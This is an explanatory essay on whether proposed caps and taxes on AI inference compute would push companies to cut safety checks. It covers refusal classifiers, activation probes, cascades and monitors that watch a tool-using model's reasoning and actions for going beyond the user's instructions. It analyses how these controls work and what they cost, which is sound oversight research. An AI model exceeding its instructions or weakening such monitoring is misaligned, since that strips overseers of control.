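# Would Per-Query Compute Limits Squeeze Out AI Safety Checks?

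## How answering a query uses computing, and where safety checks come in

Training an AI model takes weeks or months of computing on thousands of chips. Running the trained model also takes computing power each time someone sends a request, and this stage is called inference. Most of the computing in inference goes into producing the answer, but some goes into preventing or detecting harmful output or conduct. This part, which we can call safety inference, includes small programs that screen requests, other models that check the main model's work, and extra reasoning about whether to comply.

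Lawmakers and researchers have proposed capping, rationing or taxing inference to save electricity, protect jobs or slow down dangerous AI. A limit that counts all computing would include safety checks as well as answers, so a company that has to cut back might keep the answers and drop the checks.

It is uncertain how much of AI's computing per-query limits would affect. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), cites estimates that inference, the computing used to answer queries, takes as much as 80 to 90 percent of the total. But research and development took 64.5 percent of OpenAI's reported compute budget in 2024, according to *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026).

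### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help find a security flaw in a web server. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes how the system handles such a request. The service splits the text into tokens, small pieces that are often parts of words and by which companies usually bill. A fast classifier then checks every conversation only for whether it concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Because the web-server question concerns cybersecurity, the system escalates it to a second model that uses more computing. This "safety reasoner" classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

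A monitor is any model or smaller program that checks another model's input, reasoning or output. A refusal classifier is a monitor trained to detect and block requests or answers of a forbidden kind. A cascade is a chain of checks in which one that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic runs incoming prompts through classifiers that flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects.

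Meanwhile, the main model has started to reason. Current models write out a chain of thought, made up of reasoning tokens, before they answer. This is mainly meant to improve the answer, but OpenAI says that reasoning also helps its models follow policies and resist attempts to get around them. In the web-server case, some of the reasoning may be about whether the user has any right to test that server.

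As the model generates an answer, probes may also monitor its internal activity. Probes are very small classifiers, which OpenAI calls "activation classifiers". In higher-risk uses, if the probes detect a pattern that suggests harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check is complete, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A service can also add self-critique, in which the model reviews and revises its draft. In reasoning models, much of this self-critique happens in the chain of thought, without a separate step.

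If the model can use tools, such as running commands on the server, another monitor checks the chain of thought, the actions and the conversation for signs that the model is going beyond the user's instructions. The monitor runs while the model works, so it does not delay the answer, but harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI added this monitoring to all tool-using inference in its external deployment of the model, at what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost". After the reply is sent, OpenAI also checks for risk at the account level. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one, and OpenAI may restrict or ban them.

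Most of these checks sit outside the main model, and a company can add or remove them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model released under two names with different levels of safeguards. The safety reasoning inside a chain of thought is harder to remove because it is mixed in with the reasoning that produces the answer.

### The arithmetic of an answer

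The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, with the slash, is a rate, the number of such operations per second. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training has set, and for each token every working parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. So, roughly:

FLOP per query ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

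*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), a proposal for tradable computing allowances, assumes a model with half a trillion parameters and a combined prompt and response of 750 tokens. That gives 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 750, or roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP per query. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the paper's figure for OpenAI, a year of such queries uses around 10^27 FLOP, close to what it takes to train a leading model.

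Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on any given token, and only these active parameters enter the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and 37 billion active ones, so a regulator who counted them all would overstate its computing eighteenfold. In *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, the research organization Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters and 500 output tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4o and estimated 10^14 FLOP, an eighth of Bornstein and Bedi's figure. Epoch AI had to guess the parameter count because OpenAI has not disclosed it. Anyone enforcing a FLOP limit would need the active parameter count from the company.

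Epoch AI then converts computing to electricity. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but chips that serve queries spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so Epoch AI assumes they reach a tenth of that rate. One query then occupies a chip for about a second and draws about 1,050 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, which comes to 0.3 watt-hours. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured a similar figure, a median of 0.24 watt-hours for a text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant. This includes idle machines, cooling, and the supporting models for scoring, ranking and classification. It presumably includes some safety checking too, though the paper breaks down the total by hardware, not by task. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*,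 gives a newer estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a message to a free chatbot, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

Long reasoning greatly increases the energy a query uses. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, simulated queries to large models. The median query used 0.31 watt-hours when the typical answer ran to 300 tokens, and 3.91 watt-hours, 13 times as much, when it ran to 5,000, as it does with reasoning models. Ebert and colleagues found a larger gap on a public benchmark, the AI Energy Score. Reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average, and some used 150 to 700 times more than the same model without reasoning. But the benchmark runs one request at a time, which commercial services do not, and its reasoning models wrote hundreds of times more tokens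 than their plain counterparts. Thirteen is probably the better guess for a commercial chatbot, but there is no single multiplier, because energy use rises roughly in line with output length.

A few long queries therefore account for a large share of total energy use. In the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, a billion ordinary queries use about 0.7 gigawatt-hours a day. If a tenth of them are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and the long queries use well over half of it.

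### How the cost of a check grows

Safety overhead is the computing used for safety inference, as a percentage of the computing that the answer would need without it. It depends more on how the computing a check uses scales than on how clever the check is, and techniques differ widely in how they scale. Two techniques not yet described are ensembles and debate. In an ensemble, several models, or several runs of one model, answer the same question, and the service compares or combines the results. In debate, copies of a model argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or another model.

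| Technique | Extra computing | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the request | A small model reads the prompt once | Fixed per query, however long the answer |
| Probe | A little arithmetic on numbers the main model has already produced | With length, but from almost nothing |
| Monitor or classifier on reasoning and answer | A second model reads the text and gives a short verdict | With length |
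| Readable reasoning | The reasoning tokens themselves | With the length of the reasoning |
| Self-critique | The model rereads its draft, criticizes it and often writes a new one | Multiplies the whole cost, perhaps two or three times |
| Ensemble | Every member produces its own answer | Multiplies the whole cost by the number of members |
| Debate | Every debater writes in every round, and the judge reads it all | Multiplies the whole cost by debaters and rounds |

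By the formula above, a monitor with 10 billion active parameters that reads everything passing through a model with 100 billion adds about 10 percent to the computation, whether the answer is short or long. Real systems vary; the separate classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent. A monitor may use less electricity than its FLOP count suggests because it mostly reads, and a model can process input tokens in parallel but must produce output tokens one at a time. Epoch AI estimates that a query with a 10,000-token input uses about 2.5 watt-hours. By its estimates, reading a token takes roughly a third as much energy as writing one.

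Probes add very little computation. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and 100 layers, each of which produces 10,000 numbers per token. The model needs 200 billion FLOP per token, while a simple probe that reads the numbers from every layer needs about 2 million, or 0.001% as much.

Readable reasoning is harder to place in the table. If the model would have written those tokens anyway to get a better answer, only the monitor that reads them adds compute. Keeping the reasoning readable takes much more compute if a company has to give up a more efficient way of reasoning that nobody can read. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict a model's behavior from what it can observe, especially the model's reasoning tokens.

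A cascade of safety checks can add much more compute to a single query than it does on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with probes, which use little compute, and sends suspicious requests on to separate classifiers. Suppose, for illustration, that the first stage uses 1 percent of the compute needed to produce the answer, the second uses 50 percent, and 2 in 100 requests reach the second. The average overhead is then 2 percent, but the overhead for a suspicious request is 51 percent. Such a cascade would add little toward a limit on total yearly compute, but a per-query limit could affect exactly the requests that most need the check.

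### Kinds of limit

The limits under discussion count different things, and they leave a company different ways out:

- A hard per-query cap is a ceiling on the computing, tokens or energy that one request may use. Anything spent on a check is then unavailable for the answer, if the check counts toward the same request.
- A cap on speed limits FLOP/s or tokens per second. It forbids no amount of checking, but every check that runs before the reply makes the user wait longer.
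- A yearly allowance limits a company's total and may be tradable. The company can spend heavily on one query and save on another.
- A tax per token is a fixed charge on each token that a model processes or sells.
- A tax on token value is a percentage of the price. Tokens that a monitor uses internally and nobody buys could escape it.
- A tax on electricity falls on everything in the data center, the cooling included, whatever the purpose.

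"Token tax" can mean either of the two token levies, and "query" is also ambiguous. Oviedo and colleagues count one prompt and its completion as a query, so an agent that works through a task in many steps generates many queries. By that definition, a separate monitor's work is also its own query with its own limit, and a per-query cap would hardly affect it. If "query" means everything a service does in response to a user's request, the monitor and the answer share the compute allowed under one cap.

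People in AI safety have long used "safety tax" to mean everything given up to make a system safer, including computing, time, money and ability. It is not a government tax. Safety overhead is the computing part. OpenAI described another part in *Path to Astra* (2026), which warned users that extra checks can sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work. A government tax on computing can raise the safety tax without changing the overhead. If it makes all computing 10 percent more expensive, a check with a 20 percent overhead still has a 20 percent overhead but costs more money. A hard cap works differently because a company that has reached it cannot pay to go over it.

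None of these limits appears to have been in force specifically for AI inference in early 2026. Most governments did not even require companies to report how much energy inference uses. Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found that the rules mostly apply to data centers as buildings, seldom to particular models, and that few require disclosure specific to AI. The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy used in training but does not mention inference, which appears only in a voluntary code of practice. Tanner and colleagues found that the United Nations agreements they reviewed create no energy caps specific to AI. Many countries have general electricity taxes, which data centers pay like other businesses. Neither survey would cover a law passed since the spring of 2026.

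Companies routinely limit inference for commercial reasons. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI restricted how often customers could use Deep Research, a product that requires a lot of computing, and Ostrovsky writes that free chatbots use only limited computing on reasoning.

People disagree about how a legal limit would affect safety checks. Some argue that companies would cut the checks first, because they use computing without giving the customer a better answer. Others argue that the most important checks use, or will soon use, so little computing that they would survive almost any realistic limit. Still others argue that limiting the computing used to answer queries is itself a safety measure, because that computing also makes models more capable of doing harm.

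## The limits and taxes that have been proposed, and what each would count

Whether a limit would squeeze safety checks depends first on whether it counts them. These checks can include the reasoning tokens in which a model considers a request, a small monitor that the company runs for its own use, a probe, and a critique by a second model. An electricity meter registers all four, but a tax on the tokens that customers pay for might cover only the reasoning.

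None of the proposals discussed here would cap the compute used by a single query. One would limit how fast a system runs, another would ration a company's yearly inference, and most of the others are taxes meant mainly to raise money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax and a data center electricity tax, but most of the other taxes it lists, such as those on layoffs or capital gains, are not based on the amount of computing used. Three of the taxes below are bills in the U.S. Congress and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first.

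### A speed limit and a yearly ration

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a legal limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for running an AI system, to keep AI from becoming too powerful for people to control.

The number is very large compared with one answer. Bornstein and Bedi's typical query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so a system at the ceiling could handle

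10^20 ÷ (8 × 10^14) = 125,000 queries per second.

That is 10.8 billion queries a day, over four times the 2.5 billion prompts that Bornstein and Bedi attribute to OpenAI. Under Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-4o, the limit would allow a million queries a second. A server with eight H100 chips has a theoretical maximum of about 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. No company would have to drop a check from an individual answer to stay under the limit.

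The ceiling would hardly affect chatbots if each running copy of a model counted as its own system, but it could still affect a whole service if regulators treated all the copies as one. A query of 5,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10^15 FLOP by the same formula, so the ceiling would allow the service 20,000 queries a second, or 1.7 billion a day, which is fewer than OpenAI's 2.5 billion. At that limit, adding a monitor that increased computing by 10 percent would mean about 9 percent fewer answers, assuming the monitor counts as part of the system.

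Bornstein and Bedi's proposal of January 2026 works on yearly totals. They want to make AI more efficient, both to cut emissions and to help academics and smaller companies compete. Companies would need allowances for the FLOP they use in inference and could trade them, so the market would set the price, and the paper's equilibrium model predicts that companies would compute less as a result. Each company would receive free allowances according to a formula:

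allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is how much the company produces, the benchmark is a standard amount of computing per unit of output, and the assistance factor is a multiplier that raises or lowers the result. California uses a similar formula to give carbon allowances to industry.

Suppose a company answers a billion queries, the benchmark is 8 × 10^14 FLOP per query and the assistance factor is 0.9. The company receives allowances for 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, but its answers take 8 × 10^23, so it has to buy allowances for the other 0.8 × 10^23. If it also runs a monitor that adds 10 percent to its compute, it needs 8.8 × 10^23 and has to buy allowances for 1.6 × 10^23, twice as many as without the monitor.

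A regulator might try to fix this by raising the benchmark to 8.8 × 10^14 to include a typical monitor. The company's free allowances then rise to 7.92 × 10^23, and its shortfall drops to 0.88 × 10^23. If it switches the monitor off, the shortfall drops further, to 0.08 × 10^23. This saves 0.8 × 10^23 FLOP of allowances, the same amount as under the original benchmark. The higher benchmark therefore reduces the allowances the company must buy without reducing its incentive to switch off the monitor.

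### Taxes on what companies sell

Most token taxes are instead meant to make up some of the revenue the government would lose if AI replaced workers on a large scale. About three quarters of U.S. federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, according to Ramzanali.

The most developed of these plans is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it with two colleagues on August 6, 2026. He had earlier called for such a tax in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), published in The American Prospect. The tax would pay for a new federal agency that gives grants to create jobs. The House referred the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee.

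*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, gives the fullest description of the tax. Companies that develop, modify or sell access to certain large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products like chatbots, would pay either 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens they process or 3 percent of what they earn from AI services, whichever is larger. Those rates would rise if U-4, a measure of unemployment that includes people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 percent. The tax would start one year after the bill became law.

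In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the tax measures revenue as well as tokens because companies currently sell AI by the token but could change what a token is.

It is unclear whether the first measure includes tokens that nobody buys. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to the value of the tokens that companies "sell", while PRIA refers to tokens "processed". The bill's official title, in U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), refers to "token usage", which sounds closer to PRIA's version. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill defines a token as a discrete unit of data, which doesn't settle the question. A company's own monitor processes millions of tokens that the company doesn't sell, so they would be taxed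 under PRIA's wording but not under Casar's.

For most companies, though, the difference might not matter. The tax is the larger of 2 percent of the market value of a company's tokens (V) and 3 percent of its AI revenue (R), so the token measure applies only when V is more than 1.5 times R. A company that sells all its tokens at market price has V equal to R and pays 3 percent of revenue. If it adds safety checks worth 23.7 percent of the answers, the overhead that *Constitutional Classifiers* found for its separate classifiers, V rises to 1.237R. That is still below 1.5R, so its tax does not change.

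The checks would add to the tax only at a company whose processed tokens are worth much more than it earns, for instance because it has many nonpaying users or uses its own models heavily. Even there, with an overhead of 23.7 percent, a 2 percent tax would raise the cost of the checks by only half a percentage point, to about 24.2 percent of the untaxed cost of the answers. If high unemployment pushed the rate to 20 percent, the increase would be 4.7 points, though the overhead would not change.

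Buying a monitor from another company could lead to more tax than building one, because an outside supplier large enough to owe the tax would pay it on its monitoring fees. PRIA's revenue measure also includes transactions between related companies, so a developer that moved its monitors into a subsidiary might have to count the subsidiary's fees.

The bill has a different rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to Casar's office, the company that deploys such a model pays if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that adds an open-weight monitor to its service would presumably owe nothing unless the monitor replaces human reviewers.

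The token tax proposed in *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) is the academic proposal closest to the sponsors' description. It is a usage-based surcharge on inference, collected at the point of sale. *Position* argues that automation threatens tax revenue and living standards, and that AI governance researchers should study such taxes first. The tax would miss an internal monitor because no sale takes place. It would cover reasoning tokens if the customer pays for them, as developers who buy access by the token usually do. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee isn't buying a set number of tokens, so someone would have to decide what the reasoning in that subscriber's chats is worth.

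In a January 2026 article for Brookings, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, lists them as advocates of taxes on "token generation", among other things, but in the Brookings article they suggest something narrower than a tax on every token. By their logic, a chatbot's answer to a consumer is a final service, but a monitor that checks the outgoing answer is an input to producing it and should not be taxed, just as a sales tax applies to bread but not to the baker's flour.

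H.R. 10044 does not distinguish between consumers and businesses. The Tax Policy Center, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, objects that a token tax applies to productive and wasteful uses alike. It adds that a tax large enough to reduce AI use much would shrink its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue would probably do little to slow AI. Casar accepts the comparison with corporate taxes but argues that a tax on AI itself would grow with unemployment, while corporate profits might not.

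Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent levy on revenue from the use of models, according to The AI Daily Brief. The levy would not count any of the four kinds of safety inference directly, and would apply to them only to the extent that a company charges its customers more to cover their cost.

### Taxes on quantity

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced on September 24, 2026, appears to include a tax on the quantity of AI usage, regardless of price. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the bill would tax the largest technology companies on digital advertising revenue, on "excess profits" and on AI usage, which it would measure by the data generated. The money would go to worker programs and higher unemployment benefits. Roll Call reports no rates for the taxes and no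 co-sponsors for the bill.

According to a Bloomberg Tax column that Leahey (2026) quotes, the bill puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. English text takes about one byte per character and a token is about four characters, so 10 kilobytes is roughly 2,500 tokens. A 500-token answer would be a fifth of a unit, a 5,000-token chain of thought would be two units, and a one-megabyte image would be 100 units.

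Kilobytes are a poor measure of computing. A model with 500 billion active parameters does 50 times as much work to produce a given text as one with 10 billion, but the number of kilobytes is the same. The tax on a monitor would depend on which data is covered. If the tax covers only generated data, as Roll Call's description suggests, a monitor that reads a long conversation and writes a one-word verdict would owe almost nothing, because it generates only a few bytes. If the tax covers data processed, the monitor would be taxed on the whole conversation it reads.

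A tax based on a loose definition of "binary data" could apply to the internal numbers that probes read. The model in the earlier example produces a million of these numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 2 megabytes, or 200 taxable units, per token. Surely nobody intends to tax them, so the definition would need to exclude them.

Other quantity taxes are only ideas so far. In *Taxing the machine*, ranbeer reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens. The post estimates that the market processed about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. A charge of the full 50 cents would have raised about $9 billion a year if usage had stayed at that level.

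Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed a charge of a "fraction of a cent" but gave no exact figure, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. His campaign said the tax was for large-scale corporate use, not consumers. The exact figure matters because even a tenth of a cent, if charged on every token, would come to $1,000 per million tokens, many times what any ordinary model costs.

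Any flat tax on tokens also needs a legal definition of a token. Companies split text in different ways, so the same paragraph can be 100 tokens for one and 130 for another, and a company could lower its tax by retraining its model with longer tokens. H.R. 10044 guards against this by also taking revenue into account.

### Electricity and environmental rules

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Thomson Reuters reports that Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could go toward affordable housing, public lands, hazardous waste cleanup and infrastructure.

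Epoch AI puts the power use of an H100 chip at 1,050 watts, so a megawatt can power about 950 chips, and the data centers behind any popular chatbot would exceed the threshold. Ramzanali lists those who pay such taxes as data center operators, owners and investors, and cloud providers. An AI company that rents its chips would therefore pay the tax only indirectly, through higher rent.

An electricity tax covers all four kinds of safety inference but is very small per query. The tax on a query that uses 0.3 watt-hours would be 0.0003 cents. The longer reasoning queries in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues use 3.91 watt-hours, so the tax on each would be about 0.004 cents. If a monitor adds 10 percent to the energy of an ordinary query, the tax on the monitor would be 0.00003 cents, or about 30 cents per million queries.

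Environmental researchers have singled out reasoning models for using so much more energy, but they mostly propose disclosure and choice. Ebert and colleagues would require developers to report how much energy each model uses in inference. They would also give users the right to opt out of generative AI features they do not need and to choose more efficient models. These proposals set no limit or tax, so they would affect companies through their reputation and their customers' choices.

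The way a regulator measures energy could change where companies do their safety work. The AI Energy Score tests a model by itself, so reasoning tokens worsen the score, but a separate classifier isn't counted. A company that wanted a better score could shorten the model's reasoning, including the part about whether to comply, and rely more on separate classifiers. A rule that measured the whole service, as Google did for Gemini, would count both. A user who chooses a model without reasoning to save energy also gives up whatever safety the reasoning provided.

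### How each proposal treats the four checks

The table shows what each proposal would probably count. Most entries are inferences from the proposal's unit of measurement, because the published descriptions do not discuss monitors or probes.

| Proposal and unit | Reasoning tokens | Internal monitor | Probe | Second model's critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: FLOP/s | Yes | Yes, if part of the system | Yes, but almost nothing | Yes, if part of the system |
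| Bornstein and Bedi: FLOP per year | Yes | Yes | Yes, but almost nothing | Yes |
| H.R. 10044: value of tokens sold | Yes, if billed | No | No | Only if billed |
| H.R. 10044: value of tokens processed | Yes | Yes, at the monitor's own low price | No | Yes |
| H.R. 10044 and Amodei: revenue | Only through the price of the service | Only through the price | Only through the price | Only through the price |
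| Irwin and colleagues: tokens at the point of sale | Yes, if billed | No | No | Only if billed |
| Kelly: 10 kilobytes of data | Probably | Unclear; very little if only the verdict counts | Unclear | Probably |
| H.R. 10102: kilowatt-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, but almost nothing | Yes |
| Ebert and colleagues: energy disclosed per model | Yes | Not in the main model's figure | Yes, if it runs during the test | Not in the main model's figure |

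Probes do well under nearly every unit, because they process no tokens of their own and add hardly any FLOP or electricity.

None of the published descriptions mentions an exemption for safety checks. The closest provision is in H.R. 10044, which, according to PRIA, excludes some research and nonprofit uses. That exclusion might cover a university laboratory testing a new monitor, but probably not a monitor that a company runs on its customers' requests.

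### One answer under four taxes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, at $15 per million tokens, and a small monitor reads all of them at 50 cents per million. The answer costs 1.5 cents, and the monitor adds 0.05 cents, or 3.3 percent. Assume also that the answer uses 0.6 watt-hours of electricity, twice Epoch AI's estimate for 500 tokens, and that the monitor uses a tenth as much.

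| Tax | Added to the answer | Added to the monitor | Monitor's cost relative to the answer, after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | – | – | 3.3% |
| 2% of token value, monitor included | 0.03 cents | 0.001 cents | 3.3% |
| 3% of revenue | 0.045 cents | Nothing | 3.2% |
| 50 cents per million tokens, monitor included | 0.05 cents | 0.05 cents | 6.5% |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 0.0006 cents | 0.00006 cents | 3.3% |

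Only the flat token tax makes the monitor noticeably more expensive relative to the answer. It adds about 3 percent to the price of the large model and 100 percent to the price of the small one. Economists call this the Alchian–Allen effect, in which a fixed charge per unit makes the cheap version of a product relatively more expensive. With three such monitors, each reading the whole answer, their combined cost would rise from 10 percent to 19 percent of the cost of the answer.

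The amounts are still small. The flat tax raises the total cost of the answer and one monitor from 1.55 cents to 1.65 cents, and half of that increase is the tax on the answer. A critique by a second model that costs as much per token as the first would also become only about 3 percent more expensive. The flat tax falls most heavily on a small model that reads everything, the kind of check that companies have worked to make cheap. It would favor probes, which it does not tax, or a larger monitor that reads only part of the text.

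A flat tax on only billed tokens would not apply to internal monitors, but it would give companies another way to lower their tax without losing revenue. They could stop billing for reasoning tokens and charge more for the tokens in the final answer.

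## The case that limits would cut safety checks first

Under a limit that counts safety checks, a company could drop the checks, shorten its answers, serve fewer people or pay the tax. The main reason to expect it to drop the checks is that much of their benefit goes to other people.

A company that has to save computing loses sales if it takes the computing from answers, because customers notice when answers get worse and can switch to a competitor. It loses little by cutting safety checks, which customers rarely notice. When a classifier blocks a request for help with making a pathogen, it protects other people and annoys the customer who asked. Checks also mistakenly slow down or turn away customers who have done nothing wrong, so some customers may even be happier with fewer of them.

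If a company cuts its safety checks, nobody outside it is likely to find out. Until something goes wrong, a service that screens half its conversations looks the same as one that screens all of them. Serious misuse is rare, so it could take years for a problem to surface, and even then investigators might not be able to trace the harm to a missing check.

Economists have made versions of this argument about the race to develop AI. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that developers who don't bear the full risk of an accident may move money from safety to performance to get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a familiar mechanism and builds partly on a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. A binding limit on inference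 would also create a fixed pool, though companies that answer queries may not be in the same kind of race.

### A model with a term for safety

Bornstein and Bedi's paper on tradable allowances includes a simple model of how much inference a company will do. If the company uses x FLOP in a year, its loss, a measure of how badly its AI performs, is x^(−k). More computing reduces the loss, but with diminishing returns, and the positive number k sets how fast the loss falls. Each FLOP costs a. The company therefore minimizes

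x^(−k) + ax

and the best choice is x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)), where the last FLOP reduces the loss by exactly what it costs. With tradable allowances, each FLOP also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold at a price b. The full cost of a FLOP is then a + b, and the company uses

x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

Suppose k is 1 and a is 0.01. Without allowances, the company uses 10 units of computing. If an allowance also costs 0.01, it uses 7.1. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula, so a company that gets 10 sells 2.9, a company that gets 5 buys 2.1, and both use 7.1 units. This is why a more generous benchmark didn't protect the monitor in the earlier example.

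The model has no term for safety. A monitor's FLOP would add to the cost without reducing the loss, so a company that followed the model literally would never run a monitor, with or without allowances.

To see how a limit might affect safety, suppose instead that the company divides its computing between answers, q, and safety checks, s, and minimizes

q^(−k) + λs^(−m) + p(q + s).

The first term is the loss from poor answers, as before. In the second, s^(−m) is the total harm, which falls as the company does more checking, and λ (lambda) is the share the company bears, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. The price p of a unit of computing includes any tax or allowance. This extension is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from data.

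Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives kq^(−k−1) = p. Doing the same for s gives λms^(−m−1) = p. So the company chooses

q* = (k/p)^(1/(k+1)) and s* = (λm/p)^(1/(m+1)).

If the price doubles, q* falls by a factor of 2^(1/(k+1)) and s* by a factor of 2^(1/(m+1)). The table shows the result for three pairs of exponents.

| Exponents | Computing for answers | Computing for safety | Loss from poor answers | Total harm |
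|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, m = 1 | −29% | −29% | +41% | +41% |
| k = 2, m = 0.5 | −21% | −37% | +59% | +26% |
| k = 0.5, m = 2 | −37% | −21% | +26% | +59% |

None of these percentages depends on λ. With m = 1, a company that bears a hundredth of the harm buys only a tenth as much safety computing as one that bears all of it, but both cut their safety computing by 29 percent when the price doubles. So the fact that outsiders bear most of the harm explains why companies would do too little checking at any price, but not why a higher price would reduce checking more than it reduces answers.

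For limits to cut safety checks first, m has to be smaller than k. When k is 2, halving the computing for answers makes its last unit eight times as valuable, so the company soon stops cutting it. When m is 0.5, halving the safety computing makes its last unit only 2.8 times as valuable, so the company cuts it further.

Nobody seems to know whether m is smaller. Bornstein and Bedi leave k as a free parameter. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that safety improves with compute as a power law on some benchmarks, but they note that researchers have studied this far less than performance. Their evidence also concerns model development, and a classifier on a live service may behave quite differently.

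The last column of the table shows that total harm rises least in the case where the company cuts safety computing most. A low m means that harm doesn't depend much on computing, so the company can drop a lot of checking without a proportionate increase in harm. The prediction that limits will squeeze out safety checks, with disastrous results, therefore requires m to be low enough that the company cuts the checks but high enough that cutting them is disastrous.

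The damage can still be substantial in absolute terms if λ is small. Suppose k = 2, m = 0.5 and λ = 1/4, and the price rises from 1 to 2. The loss from poor answers rises by 0.37, from 0.63 to 1.00, and total harm rises by 0.52, from 2.00 to 2.52. The company bears only 0.13 of the extra harm. Everyone else bears 0.39, slightly more than the company loses from its worse answers.

Most of the proposed taxes would also fall far short of doubling the price of computing. With the same exponents, a 3 percent price increase would cut the computing for answers by 1 percent and safety computing by 2 percent. The exception is a flat tax per token. In the earlier example, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens doubled the price of a small monitor but added only about 3 percent to the price of the main model. An unequal tax like this can squeeze out checks whatever the exponents are. Even if k and m are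 both 1, the company would cut its monitoring by 29 percent and its computing for answers by less than 2 percent.

The illustration also leaves out the possibility that better answers are more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues include this in their model, in which companies divide their computing between performance and safety while they race to develop a new system. Safety computing reduces the chance of a disaster, and better performance makes safety harder to achieve. Three exponents matter:

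- α sets how fast safety improves with safety computing.
- β sets how fast performance improves with performance computing.
- θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

Jensen and colleagues find that, when the companies are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and companies respond to a higher price by halving both kinds of computing. The odds that a company avoids causing a disaster change by a factor of 0.5^(α − θβ). If θ is 2, the odds rise by 41 percent, even though the company does half as much safety work. If θ is 0.5, they fall by 16 percent. So evidence that a limit reduced safety computing wouldn't by itself show that it made AI less safe. How far this applies to inference depends on how much danger comes from the computing used for answers, and the case for limits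 rests on that danger.

### A hard cap and a fixed check

A hard cap works like a price increase that applies only when the company would otherwise exceed the cap. With k = 2, m = 0.5, λ = 1/4 and a price of 1, the company uses 1.51 units of computing in total, so a cap of 2 changes nothing. A cap of 1.16 has the same effect as doubling the price, and the company cuts its computing for answers by 21 percent and its safety computing by 37 percent.

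These formulas assume that a company can trim its safety computing bit by bit. But some checks, such as a classifier that reads the prompt once, either run in full or not at all. Suppose a per-query cap allows 10 units of computing, including the check, which always uses 2.

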